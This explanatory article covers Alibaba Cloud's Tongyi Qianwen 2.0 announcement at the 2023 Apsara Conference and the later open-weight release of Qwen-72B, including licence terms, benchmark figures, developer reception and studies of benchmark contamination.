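# Zhou Jingren's 2023 Apsara keynote and the open release of Qwen-72B

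## What did Zhou Jingren announce at the Apsara Conference in October 2023?

On 31 October 2023, Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, presented a new large language model, Tongyi Qianwen 2.0, at the company's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou. Alibaba Cloud is the computing-services arm of the Chinese internet group Alibaba. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to answer questions, write prose and produce code. Outsiders could use Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 only through Alibaba's services. The company also said that day that it would open-source a separate, smaller version of Tongyi Qianwen, with 72 billion parameters, before the end of the year. That model came out about a month later as Qwen-72B, and people could download it.

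A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. The "72B" in Qwen-72B means that it has 72 billion parameters. A model with more parameters is usually more capable and costs more to run.

A model has open weights if the company that made it publishes its parameters, or "weights". Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. The company may still keep the training data secret. Alibaba usually calls such releases "open source". A closed model stays on the company's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

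In 2023 Alibaba used the name "Tongyi Qianwen" for its hosted service and "Qwen" for the models it released for download. Each line had its own version numbers, so Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 is not Qwen2, the downloadable series released in June 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that Alibaba launched Qwen2 only a month after Tongyi Qianwen 2.5, a closed model.

### Zhou and the conference

Zhou worked on databases before he worked on language models. He studied computer science at the University of Science and Technology of China, earned a doctorate at Columbia University and then spent about eleven years at Microsoft. When Alibaba Cloud appointed him chief scientist in 2016, GeekWire reported that he had spent four years at Microsoft as a database researcher and nearly seven as a manager working on big-data architecture and distributed computing. Most of the papers he lists on his personal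 page at Columbia are about querying very large data sets on many machines at once.

Sources disagree about when Zhou joined Alibaba. The biography in Fudan University's *Vice President of Ali Cloud* gives July 2016. *Jingren Zhou Recognized as ACM Fellow for Pioneering Contributions to Cloud Computing*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, and China Economic Review's *Alibaba names AI-lab leader as new group partner* both give 2015. According to GeekWire, his LinkedIn profile listed him as a vice president of the group from June 2015, so July 2016 is probably when he was appointed at the cloud unit. He later ran search and recommendation for Alibaba's shopping sites and, from 2020, led its work on large models. A timeline beside Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026) dates his promotion to chief technology officer to late 2022. Caixin marks the timeline as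 AI-generated, but Alibaba was certainly using the title for him by April 2023.

Apsara began as a gathering of developers and had been running for 15 years by 2023, according to Alibaba Group's *2023 APSARA Conference* (2023). It is held in Yunqi Town, a district of Hangzhou, so Chinese reports call it the Yunqi Conference. Alibaba Cloud launches major products at the conference. The 2023 edition lasted three days and had more than 500 sessions.

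### From April to September 2023

Alibaba had first shown Tongyi Qianwen on 11 April 2023. Zhou announced it at a company summit, as 鍾 reported for the Chinese-language financial site cnyes, and told businesses they could use the model as it was or combine it with their own industry knowledge to train their own. His examples included customer service agents, shopping guides and voice assistants. At first, Alibaba Cloud opened the model only to business customers in China for beta testing and to developers there who applied for API access (Alibaba Cloud, 2023).

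The first open release, on 3 August, consisted of Qwen-7B, a base model that only predicts text, and Qwen-7B-Chat, the same model further trained to follow instructions. TechNode described Alibaba as the first Chinese tech giant to make such a release. Companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users could use the models commercially for free, while those with more had to request a licence. In the announcement, which Newswit published as *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Its 7-Billion-Parameter LLM Models*, Zhou said the aim was to "promote inclusive technologies" and help more developers and small and medium-sized firms benefit from generative AI.

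In September, Alibaba opened the hosted service to the general public. The company said it could do so because the Chinese authorities had approved the model's registration, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba opens AI model Tongyi Qianwen to the public* (2023) reported that Alibaba also promised to release an open-source version soon, free for commercial use. By the time Zhou spoke at Apsara in October, Alibaba had also released a 14-billion-parameter model. Anyone could then use the closed model through the hosted service or download either of two small models.

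### Tongyi Qianwen 2.0

Alibaba Cloud's conference programme, *Speakers* (2023), lists Zhou's keynote as "Ubiquitous Computing Power, Intelligence-led Future". He also gave a talk on AI-driven cloud computing at the conference's Tech Forum.

In its press release that day, Alibaba Cloud (2023) said the new model had "a few hundreds of billions of parameters" and called it a substantial upgrade of the April version. The company credited the improvement to greater size and a better "alignment technique", meaning the training that gets a model to do what its users ask, but did not describe the technique. It claimed gains in understanding complicated instructions, copywriting, reasoning, memory and avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

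The company cited benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as evidence. The longer version of the announcement, on Alibaba Cloud's blog (2023), lists five. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. GSM8K has school arithmetic word problems, and MATH has harder, competition-style problems. ARC-C has difficult school science questions, and BBH has tasks chosen because earlier models did badly on them. The company wrote that Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 "surpassed some leading large language models" on these benchmarks, but it did not name those models or publish any scores.

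Sanbei (2023) gave more detail in *Here comes the Alibaba Cloud big model "Family Bucket"!*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Sanbei put the number of test sets at ten and named three: MMLU again, AGIEval, which draws on admission and qualification exams, and C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. Sanbei also reported that, by Alibaba Cloud's own assessment, the new model clearly beat GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, and had both wins and losses against OpenAI's GPT-4.

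That last claim, of wins and losses against GPT-4, would also be true of a model that won one test and lost nine, and without the scores nobody outside the company could tell how close the two were. Sanbei wrote more cautiously that Alibaba was speeding up its pursuit of GPT-4, which implies that it had not caught up. Together the two accounts name seven benchmarks, but neither gives an exact parameter count or any details of the training data, including the number of tokens.

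Alibaba Cloud made Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 available to the public that day through its website, a new mobile app and an API. Sanbei gave the model a holiday photograph and asked where the sea in it was, and the model inferred Thailand from a long-tailed boat. People could use the model only on Alibaba's machines, because it was not available to download.

### Industry models and the platform

Alongside the general model, Zhou introduced eight specialized models for customer support, legal advice, healthcare, finance, document management, audio and video, programming, and the creation of fictional characters. Jiang (2023), in *Alibaba's cloud unit unveils new suite of industry-specific digital tools*, reported that Alibaba had built them on Tongyi Qianwen 2.0. The company trained them on data from each industry, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Releases LLM Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 and Industry-specific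 Models* (2023), which gives the example of a healthcare model that reads medical reports, identifies health problems and gives users medical advice. The announcement doesn't include an error rate for this model, which would be important for a model that gives medical advice.

Some of the eight were finished products. Tongyi Xingchen, listed first by The Story Thailand, lets users create a character and chat with it. According to Sanbei, Tongyi Tingwu, an assistant for work and study, already had more than a million users and processed over 50,000 audio and video files a day. Sanbei based its headline, that Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 "defeated 80% of Python users", on the programming assistant, Tongyi Lingma. The claim rests on one beginner's exercise, finding the length of the last word in a line of text. Sites that mark such exercises generally rank correct answers by how fast the code runs, so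 the figure is weak evidence of programming ability.

Zhou then announced the GenAI Service Platform, called Bailian in Chinese, a set of tools companies could use to build applications on top of a language model or adapt a model to their own data. Alibaba Cloud told Sanbei's outlet that a developer could build an application in five minutes and a company could have its own model in a few hours. The platform also offered other firms' models. One early customer, an energy-services company, had used it to build an assistant that explains electricity bills, and reported 70% fewer complaints.

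The other announcements concerned infrastructure. Alibaba Cloud had upgraded the platform customers use to train their own models, and said the platform could now link up to 100,000 processors. The company also announced new database and container services, and cloud credits of up to $120,000 for promising start-ups.

Zhou's remarks to reporters fit this emphasis. He told Sanbei and others that the change AI was bringing was, in essence, an upgrade of the whole computing system underneath it. He said Alibaba Cloud's real goal was to give developers and customers large models, not to make consumer apps. One would expect this view from someone who had spent two decades on data infrastructure, and from a company that earns its money by renting out computers.

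### The promise of a 72-billion-parameter model

The press release has one sentence about the open model, near the end, in a paragraph about support for the AI community: Alibaba Cloud "plans to opensource its 72 billion-parameter version of Tongyi Qianwen later this year". It gives no exact date, licence or test results for the model. Fan (2023), in *Alibaba Cloud unveils Tongyi Qianwen 2.0*, a report for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, attributed the plan to Zhou personally.

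The promised open model would still be about five times the size of the largest Alibaba had opened until then, which had 14 billion parameters. If "a few hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, Tongyi Qianwen 2.0, the closed model presented on stage, was nearly three times as large as the promised one. Chinese reports used a looser expression, "hundred-billion level", which could mean fewer parameters, but the closed model was larger on either reading. Alibaba announced no plan to open it.

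Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 was closed because Alibaba kept its weights private. Zhou called Alibaba's models "proprietary" in the release, where he hoped that "our proprietary models can deliver real values to our customers", but he seems to have used the word for anything Alibaba had developed itself, whether open or closed. When he gave Qwen-7B away in August, he had spoken of "open-sourcing our proprietary large language models".

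According to the release, ModelScope, Alibaba's website for sharing models, had more than 2,300 models and over 100 million downloads by October, up from the 800 models and 16 million downloads the company had reported in April. ModelScope is comparable to the American site Hugging Face. The totals cover every developer's models on the site, so they suggest growing demand for downloadable models in China but don't measure demand for Qwen.

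### Joe Tsai's "most open cloud"

The best-known line of the day came from Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba Group, who said in his opening remarks that Alibaba wanted to be "the most open cloud in the era of AI". The programme lists his remarks just before Zhou's keynote. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported the two men's statements separately in *Alibaba's cloud unit now serves 80% of Chinese tech companies*. Zhou's quotations there are about helping customers and cutting the cost of generative AI, and they do not mention openness.

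Tsai was talking about more than model weights. He hoped that Alibaba's cloud, the computers and software it rents out, would make AI easier and cheaper to develop and use, especially for small and medium-sized firms. He said that 80% of China's technology companies and half of its large-model companies ran on Alibaba Cloud. Some of those large-model companies competed directly with Tongyi Qianwen. One was Baichuan, whose head, Wang Xiaochuan, spoke in the same session as Zhou and thanked Alibaba Cloud for its help in training. In BTW Media's *Apsara 2023 opens with cutting-edge AI* (2023), Tsai goes further, saying that "without openness, there is no ecology, and there is no future without ecology". "Ecology" here means an ecosystem, the other firms and developers who build on a company's products.

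In October 2023, Alibaba's cloud was open in Tsai's sense, with rivals' models running on it and cheap access for small firms, but Alibaba kept its own best model closed. About a month later, when Qwen-72B came out, Zhou used the phrase himself in an announcement about models that people could download. "We aspire to become the most open cloud", he said in Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Makes More LLMs Available to Support Open-Source Community*.

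## What were Qwen-14B and Qwen-72B, and how open were they?

Qwen-14B was the largest model Alibaba had released for download when Zhou spoke at Apsara. It came out on 25 September 2023 with a chat version and a research paper. Qwen-72B, the model Alibaba promised at the conference, followed at the end of November. Anyone could download both, and most companies could use them commercially for free, but Alibaba did not release the training data.

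### How Alibaba built Qwen-14B

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai et al., 2023) describes models with 1.8 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Zhou is one of its 48 authors, but they are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much of the work he did. The report doesn't cover Qwen-72B because that model came out two months later. Alibaba documented it more briefly, in its code repository and on the model's download page, or "model card".

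The team started from the design of LLaMA, a family of open-weight models from Meta. LLaMA is a Transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from the tokens before it. Qwen-14B has 40 of these layers. The team made some small changes, such as adding a few extra parameters to the attention calculation to help the model handle texts longer than those it was trained on. It also added common Chinese characters and words to a vocabulary that OpenAI uses for GPT-4, bringing the total to about 152,000 tokens. As a result, a Chinese sentence takes fewer tokens and less computation to process.

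The team trained the base model on 3 trillion tokens of web pages, encyclopedias, books and code, much of it in English and Chinese. They removed duplicates and used other models to filter out low-quality or offensive text.

The team turned the base model into a chat model in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the team still trained the model to predict tokens, but on example conversations, including some that dealt with violence, bias and pornography. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rated several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. The team then adjusted the chat model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

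Bai and colleagues had three people rank the models' answers to each of 300 instructions in Chinese. The RLHF version of Qwen-14B did much better than the version with supervised fine-tuning alone, though worse than GPT-4. However, the Qwen team's repository still marked the RLHF models "not released yet" after Qwen-72B came out. People who downloaded Qwen-14B-Chat therefore got the weaker version, with supervised fine-tuning alone.

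Qwen-14B was strong for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the base model got 66.3% right, against 55.0% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. It beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three of seven tests: Chinese exam questions, competition mathematics and programming. According to Bai and colleagues, it lagged behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The team trained the model on passages of 2,048 tokens, and at first it predicted much longer text very poorly. The team fixed this without further training by changing how the model calculates attention when it runs. At 8,192 tokens, this reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 335 to 3.2.

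### Qwen-72B and the models released with it

Qwen-72B is much larger than Qwen-14B, with 80 layers instead of 40, but it was trained on the same amount of text, 3 trillion tokens. Its context, the amount of text it can process at once, is 32,768 tokens, or roughly 50 pages. To test whether the chat version could use its full context, the team hid a piece of information at different points in long documents and asked the model to find it. *Qwen-72B-Chat*, Alibaba Cloud's model card for the chat version, reports that the model did so reliably.

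IT之家's *阿里云宣布通义千问 720 亿参数模型开源* (2023), a report on a Chinese technology news site, lists ten downloads in the release. Qwen-72B came as a base model, a chat model and two quantised copies of the chat model. Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits, here 8 or 4 instead of 16. Qwen-1.8B, the smallest model in the paper, came in the same four versions. The other two downloads were Qwen-Audio, which accepts speech, music and other sounds as well as text, and its chat version. Alibaba Cloud said that Qwen-Audio could perform more than 30 tasks, such as transcribing speech in several languages, and that the chat version could detect emotion in a speaker's voice.

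Sources give three different dates for the release of Qwen-72B. The repository gives 30 November 2023, and the file history of the model's Hugging Face page (Qwen, 2023) has an entry from the same day. In the China Daily report *Alibaba unveils new Tongyi Qianwen AI language model*, Fan (2023) wrote that Alibaba unveiled the model "on Friday", which was 1 December. Alibaba's own English article gives the day as "Monday", probably 4 December, since it describes the models as already available. Most likely, Alibaba uploaded the files on 30 November, announced them in China the next day and published the English article after the weekend. All three dates are within Alibaba's end-of-year deadline.

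### Who could run them

To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. Alibaba published Qwen-72B with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each parameter, so its 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits each, they take up 36 GB.

The table compares this arithmetic with the memory that the Qwen team measured while each model was writing 2,048 tokens.

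| Model | 16 bits: parameters alone | 16 bits: measured | 4 bits: parameters alone | 4 bits: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 3.6 GB | 4.2 GB | 0.9 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Qwen-14B | 28 GB | 30.2 GB | 7 GB | 13.0 GB |
| Qwen-72B | 144 GB | 144.7 GB | 36 GB | 48.9 GB |

The measured figures are higher because a model also needs working memory. The gap is widest at 4 bits, probably because quantisation leaves some parts of the model at 16 bits.

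At full precision, Qwen-72B needed two Nvidia A100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The 4-bit version fitted on one. Companies, university laboratories and anyone willing to rent such a machine could therefore run the model, but most people could not run it at home. The 4-bit Qwen-14B would fit on a good gaming graphics card. Qwen-1.8B could run on an ordinary laptop, and Alibaba said it could also run on a phone without an internet connection.

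Quantising the Qwen-72B chat model to 4 bits reduced its accuracy only slightly. According to Alibaba Cloud, its MMLU score fell from 74.4% to 73.4%, and its score on a programming test from 64.6% to 61.6%.

Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model. The repository included a script for Q-LoRA, a method that reduces the memory needed by leaving the quantised parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. Developers could use it to fine-tune Qwen-72B on a single A100, with at least 61 GB of memory. Qwen-14B needed about 19 GB and Qwen-1.8B about 6 GB.

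### How good they were

The model card compares Qwen-72B-Chat with Meta's and OpenAI's models on several tests. The table shows percentage scores on MMLU, GSM8K (arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks, scored by running the code). Where the card gives two scores for a Qwen model, the table shows the higher one.

| Chat model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 63.8 | 59.3 | 32.3 |
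| Qwen-14B | 66.5 | 60.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-72B | 75.0 | 76.4 | 64.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.0 | 91.4 | 86.6 |

Qwen-72B scored far above Llama 2 70B, a model of almost the same size, and well below GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less clear because one of the numbers on the card looks like a mistake. The card lists 73.2 for GPT-3.5 on both GSM8K and HumanEval, but Bai and colleagues had reported 78.2 on GSM8K two months earlier. If the earlier figure is right, Qwen-72B-Chat beat GPT-3.5 on only one of these three tests. According to the repository, Qwen-72B outperformed GPT-3.5 on seven out of ten.

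Fan wrote that the model did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "in many tasks", but it beat GPT-4 mainly in Chinese. On C-Eval, the set of Chinese exam questions, the model card lists scores of 82.9% for Qwen-72B-Chat and 69.9% for GPT-4. Yi-34B, an open model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, came close to Qwen-72B with less than half as many parameters. Its base model scored 76.3% on MMLU, against 77.4% for Qwen-72B's.

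These are Alibaba's own figures, but Hugging Face tested the base model separately for its public leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* gives an MMLU score within a tenth of a point of Alibaba's. On GSM8K it gives 70.4%, while Alibaba reported 78.9%. Hugging Face showed the model five worked examples before each question and Alibaba showed it eight, which may explain part of the difference.

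Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, on which the best model now scores 173. Epoch AI's *Qwen-14B* gives that model a score of 102 and ranks it 218th of 248, down from 9th of 26 at its release. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, including when Qwen-72B came out. Alibaba's open models matched the first version of GPT-4 in June 2024, when the company released Qwen2-72B. Epoch AI's *Qwen2-72B* now ranks that model 187th, so the older Qwen-72B probably falls between it and Qwen-14B. *Qwen Chat 72B*, a page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the chat model as deprecated and recommends a newer Qwen model with less than half as many parameters.

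### What the licences allowed

Alibaba released Qwen-14B and Qwen-72B under its own licence, the Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement. The agreement is dated 3 August 2023, the day Qwen-7B came out, and Alibaba later used it for other models, such as Qwen1.5-110B. It lets anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute the models free of charge, as long as they pass on the agreement and mark any files they have changed. As with Qwen-7B, companies with more than 100 million monthly users need a separate licence for commercial use, which affected only the largest consumer services.

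The repository's instruction to commercial users, "fill out the form to apply", seemed to imply that they all needed approval. The agreement has no such requirement for companies below the limit, and the wording in the Chinese text of the model card is only that commercial users are welcome to fill in the form.

A more important restriction for developers was a ban on using the models or their output "to improve any other large language model", except Tongyi Qianwen itself and models derived from it. A start-up could fine-tune Qwen-72B and sell the result, but it could not use Qwen-72B's answers to train a Llama model or one of its own design. Many developers train models on the answers of a stronger one because this is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. Under the clause, they could do so only within the Qwen family, although Alibaba would have found violations hard to detect.

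Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou hear any disputes. Alibaba accepts no responsibility for the safety of the models or their output. Users who break the terms can lose the licence and must then delete their copies of the models.

Qwen-1.8B, the model best suited to phone apps, had a stricter licence. It allowed only research use, and anyone who wanted to use the model commercially, including in an app, had to contact Alibaba for permission first. Alibaba promoted the model in its English article both as a cheap option for research and as a way to run applications on phones.

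### What Alibaba published and what it kept

Alibaba published the parameters of Qwen-72B's base and chat models, along with code to run them, fine-tune them and repeat the benchmark tests. The code in the repository was under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without the restrictions placed on the models. For the smaller models, developers also had the technical report, with details such as the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters.

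Alibaba did not publish the training data or the full code for training a model from scratch. Bai and colleagues name the types of text they used, but not the sources or the proportions. They call two of their human preference datasets "proprietary". The company also did not release the models behind its paid API, which it calls "in-house versions" in the repository, so a developer who tried Qwen through the API could not be sure of downloading the same model.

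Without the training data, the benchmark scores are harder to trust. If test questions appear in a model's training text, it can score well by remembering the answers. Bai and colleagues say they removed examples that overlapped with the test questions from the instructions and answers they had mixed into the training text. They do not describe a similar check on the web pages and books, and outsiders cannot do one without the data.

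For these reasons "open weights" is a more exact term than Alibaba's "open source". Open-source software comes with the code its programmers wrote, under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and training code, because training produces the parameters. People cannot use the parameters alone to rebuild Qwen-72B or find out what it learned from. The limits on large companies and on training other models would also rule out the term "open source" in its strict sense. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) later used the term "open-weight" for the models the Qwen team released for download.

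## How did the press and developers receive the models?

Most international reports on Zhou's keynote covered the closed model, Tongyi Qianwen 2.0, and didn't mention the open model Alibaba had promised. Developers could judge only the models they could download. Qwen-14B was already one of the most popular base models in an international competition when Zhou spoke, and in February 2024 a model derived from Qwen-72B took first place in an influential ranking of open models.

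### News reports on the keynote

In *Alibaba upgrades AI model Tongyi Qianwen, releases industry-specific models*, a Reuters story, Ye (2023) presented the keynote as part of an "intensifying AI race". Ye wrote that "hundreds of billions" of parameters made the new model one of the most powerful in the world by that measure, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020, and Meta's Llama 2, which had 70 billion. The Philippine news site Rappler carried the same story.

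The parameter count came from Alibaba, and such counts are a poor guide to quality, as the much smaller Yi-34B soon showed. GPT-3 was also three years old by then. Ye gave readers some reason for caution, reporting that more than 130 Chinese models were already on the market and that Alibaba's rival Tencent was claiming its model beat GPT-4 at processing Chinese.

CNBC focused on competition in cloud computing, comparing Alibaba's new platform for business customers with similar services from Microsoft and Amazon. Newsio republished the story as *Chinese tech giant Alibaba launches upgraded AI model to challenge Microsoft, Amazon*. The technology site The Decoder presented OpenAI as the rival in *Alibaba unveils GPT-4 competitor "Tongyi Qianwen 2.0" and eight industry-specific models*, a single paragraph with no test results to support the headline's comparison.

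None of these three reports mentions the 72-billion-parameter model, which is unsurprising given how little space it had in Alibaba's press release. China Daily reported the plan to release it, but most outlets did not cover it until 9 November, when Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, repeated the promise at an internet conference in Wuzhen. TrendForce ran a separate article, *Alibaba to Open Source China's Largest AI Model* (2023), but its headline was misleading because Alibaba's own closed model was larger. The 72-billion-parameter model would be the largest that any Chinese company had opened.

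### The comparison with GPT-4

Fan told China Daily readers that Qwen-72B did better than GPT-4 "in many tasks", but the report did not name the tasks or give any scores. Alibaba claimed less in its English announcement on Alizila, saying that Qwen-72B had outperformed "other major open-source models" on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The announcement does not mention GPT-4.

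By Alibaba's own figures, the chat version scored well below GPT-4 on those three tests. Fan may have mixed up two comparisons, because Alibaba said elsewhere that Qwen-72B beat GPT-3.5 on most tests. Either way, the China Daily report made the model sound much closer to the world's best than Alibaba's figures showed.

Alibaba also said that Qwen-72B was better at role-playing and imitating writing styles, which matter for personalised chatbots, but gave no scores for either.

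### Downloads and opinion in the first months

In the same announcement, Alibaba said people had downloaded its earlier open models more than 1.5 million times since August 2023. The figure covers downloads of Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B, Qwen-VL (which accepts images) and their chat versions on ModelScope and Hugging Face. It doesn't include Qwen-72B, which had just come out.

The download figure suggests real interest in the small models, but nobody can work out from it how many people were using them. One developer may download a model many times, and automated systems often fetch a fresh copy whenever they start. A company, however, may download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it.

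Lin Junyang, who was in charge of opening up Alibaba's models, described how opinion had changed by April 2024. In a post quoted in Cao's *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models*, he wrote that after the 72B release "people felt that Tongyi Qianwen has risen to a higher level than before". Lin was posting on an Alibaba platform about his own team's work, and Cao was writing for a newspaper that Alibaba owns. But Lin also conceded that Meta and the French start-up Mistral AI still led the world in open models, which makes his remark easier to believe.

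### A competition built on open models

A contest at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, offers better evidence of how developers received the models. Contestants had 24 hours to fine-tune an open base model from an approved list on a single GPU. One track used an A100 with 40 GB of memory and the other an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 182 teams registered and made 225 submissions. The most popular base models were Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B.

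Qwen-14B had been out only a month when the competition closed on 25 October 2023. Many teams must therefore have adopted it quickly, some after weeks of work on other models. The organisers had no obvious reason to favour Alibaba, as their analysis's lead author worked at Meta. They did invite Keming Lu, an Alibaba researcher, to speak about the models at the conference, according to the programme entry *Qwen* (Lu, 2023).

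A team from the Chinese data company Percent Technology (百分点科技) won the A100 track. In slides for the conference, the company explained that the team had fine-tuned Qwen-14B and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, on the same data. The team chose Qwen-14B for its "outstanding performance" and because it was the second fastest to train. Xebia's *Winning Recipe for Finetuning LLMs*, a participant's account, adds that the team fitted Qwen-14B into 40 GB without needing to quantise it, by training only a very small add-on.

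A larger model did not guarantee success in this track. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) describes an entry that used Llama 2 70B, five times the size of Qwen-14B. The entry came seventh of 33 teams on the tasks contestants knew in advance and eleventh of 17 on the hidden ones. The team attributed the hidden-task result partly to metrics that came back empty.

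Qwen-14B came second in the 4090 track, behind an entry built on Mistral-7B, a model half its size. Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh (2024), who built the winning entry, describe it in *Birbal* and give the scores of the top three. Each score reflects how often an entry beat the others, and the hidden tasks counted for two thirds of the final result.

| Place | Base model | Known tasks | Hidden tasks | Final score |
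|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 | Qwen-14B | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The Qwen-14B entry was the best of the three on the known tasks and the worst on the hidden ones. According to Saroufim and colleagues, the team behind it, which placed second, wrote rules to recognise the type of each task and send it to a specialised model. Such a system will tend to do badly on tasks its makers did not foresee, so the team's method is at least as likely to explain the result as a weakness of Qwen-14B on unfamiliar tasks.

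Across all the finalists, scores on the known tasks had almost no correlation with scores on the hidden ones (−0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track). The known tasks included MMLU and GSM8K, two of the benchmarks Alibaba used to advertise its models.

### Descendants of Qwen-72B on the leaderboard

Most of the top teams had picked their base model from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six tests. In early February 2024, Smaug-72B reached the top of the leaderboard. VentureBeat reported that it was the first open model to average more than 80, and that it beat GPT-3.5 on several popular benchmarks. The American start-up Abacus AI released Smaug-72B, and its chief executive called the model "the world's best open-source foundation model". It was a fine-tuned version of Qwen-72B, so Alibaba had done the most expensive part of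 the work.

Another descendant, MoMo-72B, averaged 78.55. Its model card, Moreh's *MoMo-72B-lora-1.8.7-DPO*, traces it back to Qwen-72B through two rounds of fine-tuning and gives its score on each test. Fine-tuning had improved the model's arithmetic but not its general knowledge. It scored 78.6% on GSM8K, about eight points more than Hugging Face had measured for Qwen-72B, and 77.1% on MMLU, slightly less than the original.

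There are good reasons to be cautious about the ranking. *ConStat* (2024) tested the top three 7-billion-parameter models on the same leaderboard for contamination, where what a model saw in training raises its score above its real ability. All three were contaminated, with scores inflated by more than ten percentage points on three benchmarks. With thousands of models on the list, some of those at the top were also probably lucky or tuned to the tests by their makers. The study did not run this test on Smaug-72B, so that model's lead may have been genuine.

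Hugging Face later rebuilt the leaderboard with harder tests, and some models moved by as many as 59 places. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the chat version of Qwen2-72B, from a newer generation of Alibaba's models, came first in the new ranking.

### Contamination, licences and memory

Researchers found signs that the first Qwen models had been trained on some benchmark questions. A model trained on a text can usually continue it word for word, but does worse if someone rewords it. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) used this difference to test models on GSM8K, which has separate training and test problems. Qwen-14B predicted the next five tokens correctly 48% of the time on the training problems and 24% of the time on reworded versions. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, both figures were about 13%.

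On the test problems, the gap for Qwen-14B was much smaller, with 26% on the originals and 22% on the reworded versions. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba trained the model on the benchmark's training set, not on the test problems. This is common and within the rules, but it gives the model an advantage over models that weren't trained on that set. The evidence that Qwen-1.8B was trained on the test problems is stronger, since its figures were 39% on the originals and 27% on the reworded versions.

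*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a rival Chinese model, gives similar results from a different method. It measures loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Qwen-14B had a loss of 0.5 on the training problems and 1.15 on the test problems, while Llama 2 7B had about 1.5 on both. The five-token test showed the same pattern in InternLM2-7B, so it was not unique to Alibaba's models. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a collection of such findings, lists the whole Qwen family for the MATH benchmark, alongside a model from another Chinese developer.

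The licence also drew some criticism. When Alibaba released its first models, another DeepLearning.AI article, *China's LLMs Open Up*, called them "open source for some users" because the largest companies needed permission. At least one developer, Moreh, seems to have given the terms little attention, since it labelled MoMo-72B with the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, instead of Alibaba's own agreement.

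Memory was a more practical obstacle for people with a single gaming card. Xebia reports that the winners of the 4090 track tried Qwen-14B but preferred Mistral-7B, partly because it needed less memory and ran faster. Moreh converted its model's parameters to the format of Meta's Llama before submitting the model to the leaderboard, presumably because more software supported that format.

### The scale of use in 2026

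By August 2026 Qwen was the most downloaded family of open models in the world. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The Qwen figure is more than a thousand times the total Alibaba announced in December 2023, even though it covers only Hugging Face.

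Alibaba's own figure is more than 3 billion downloads. China Daily says this is a cumulative total across all platforms, but Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says all 3 billion came in the past six months. The cumulative reading is more likely because Liu Dayiheng, the new head of Qwen, presented the same number at the Apsara Conference in September 2026 beside Alibaba's running total of more than 460 open models, according to DoNews' *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026).

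Counts of models derived from Qwen also differ. Alibaba gives more than 300,000, while Hugging Face found 151,448 on its own site, 2.6 times as many as it found for Meta's models. Many of these derivatives involved little new work, since the counts treat a quantised copy the same as a model that took months to adapt.

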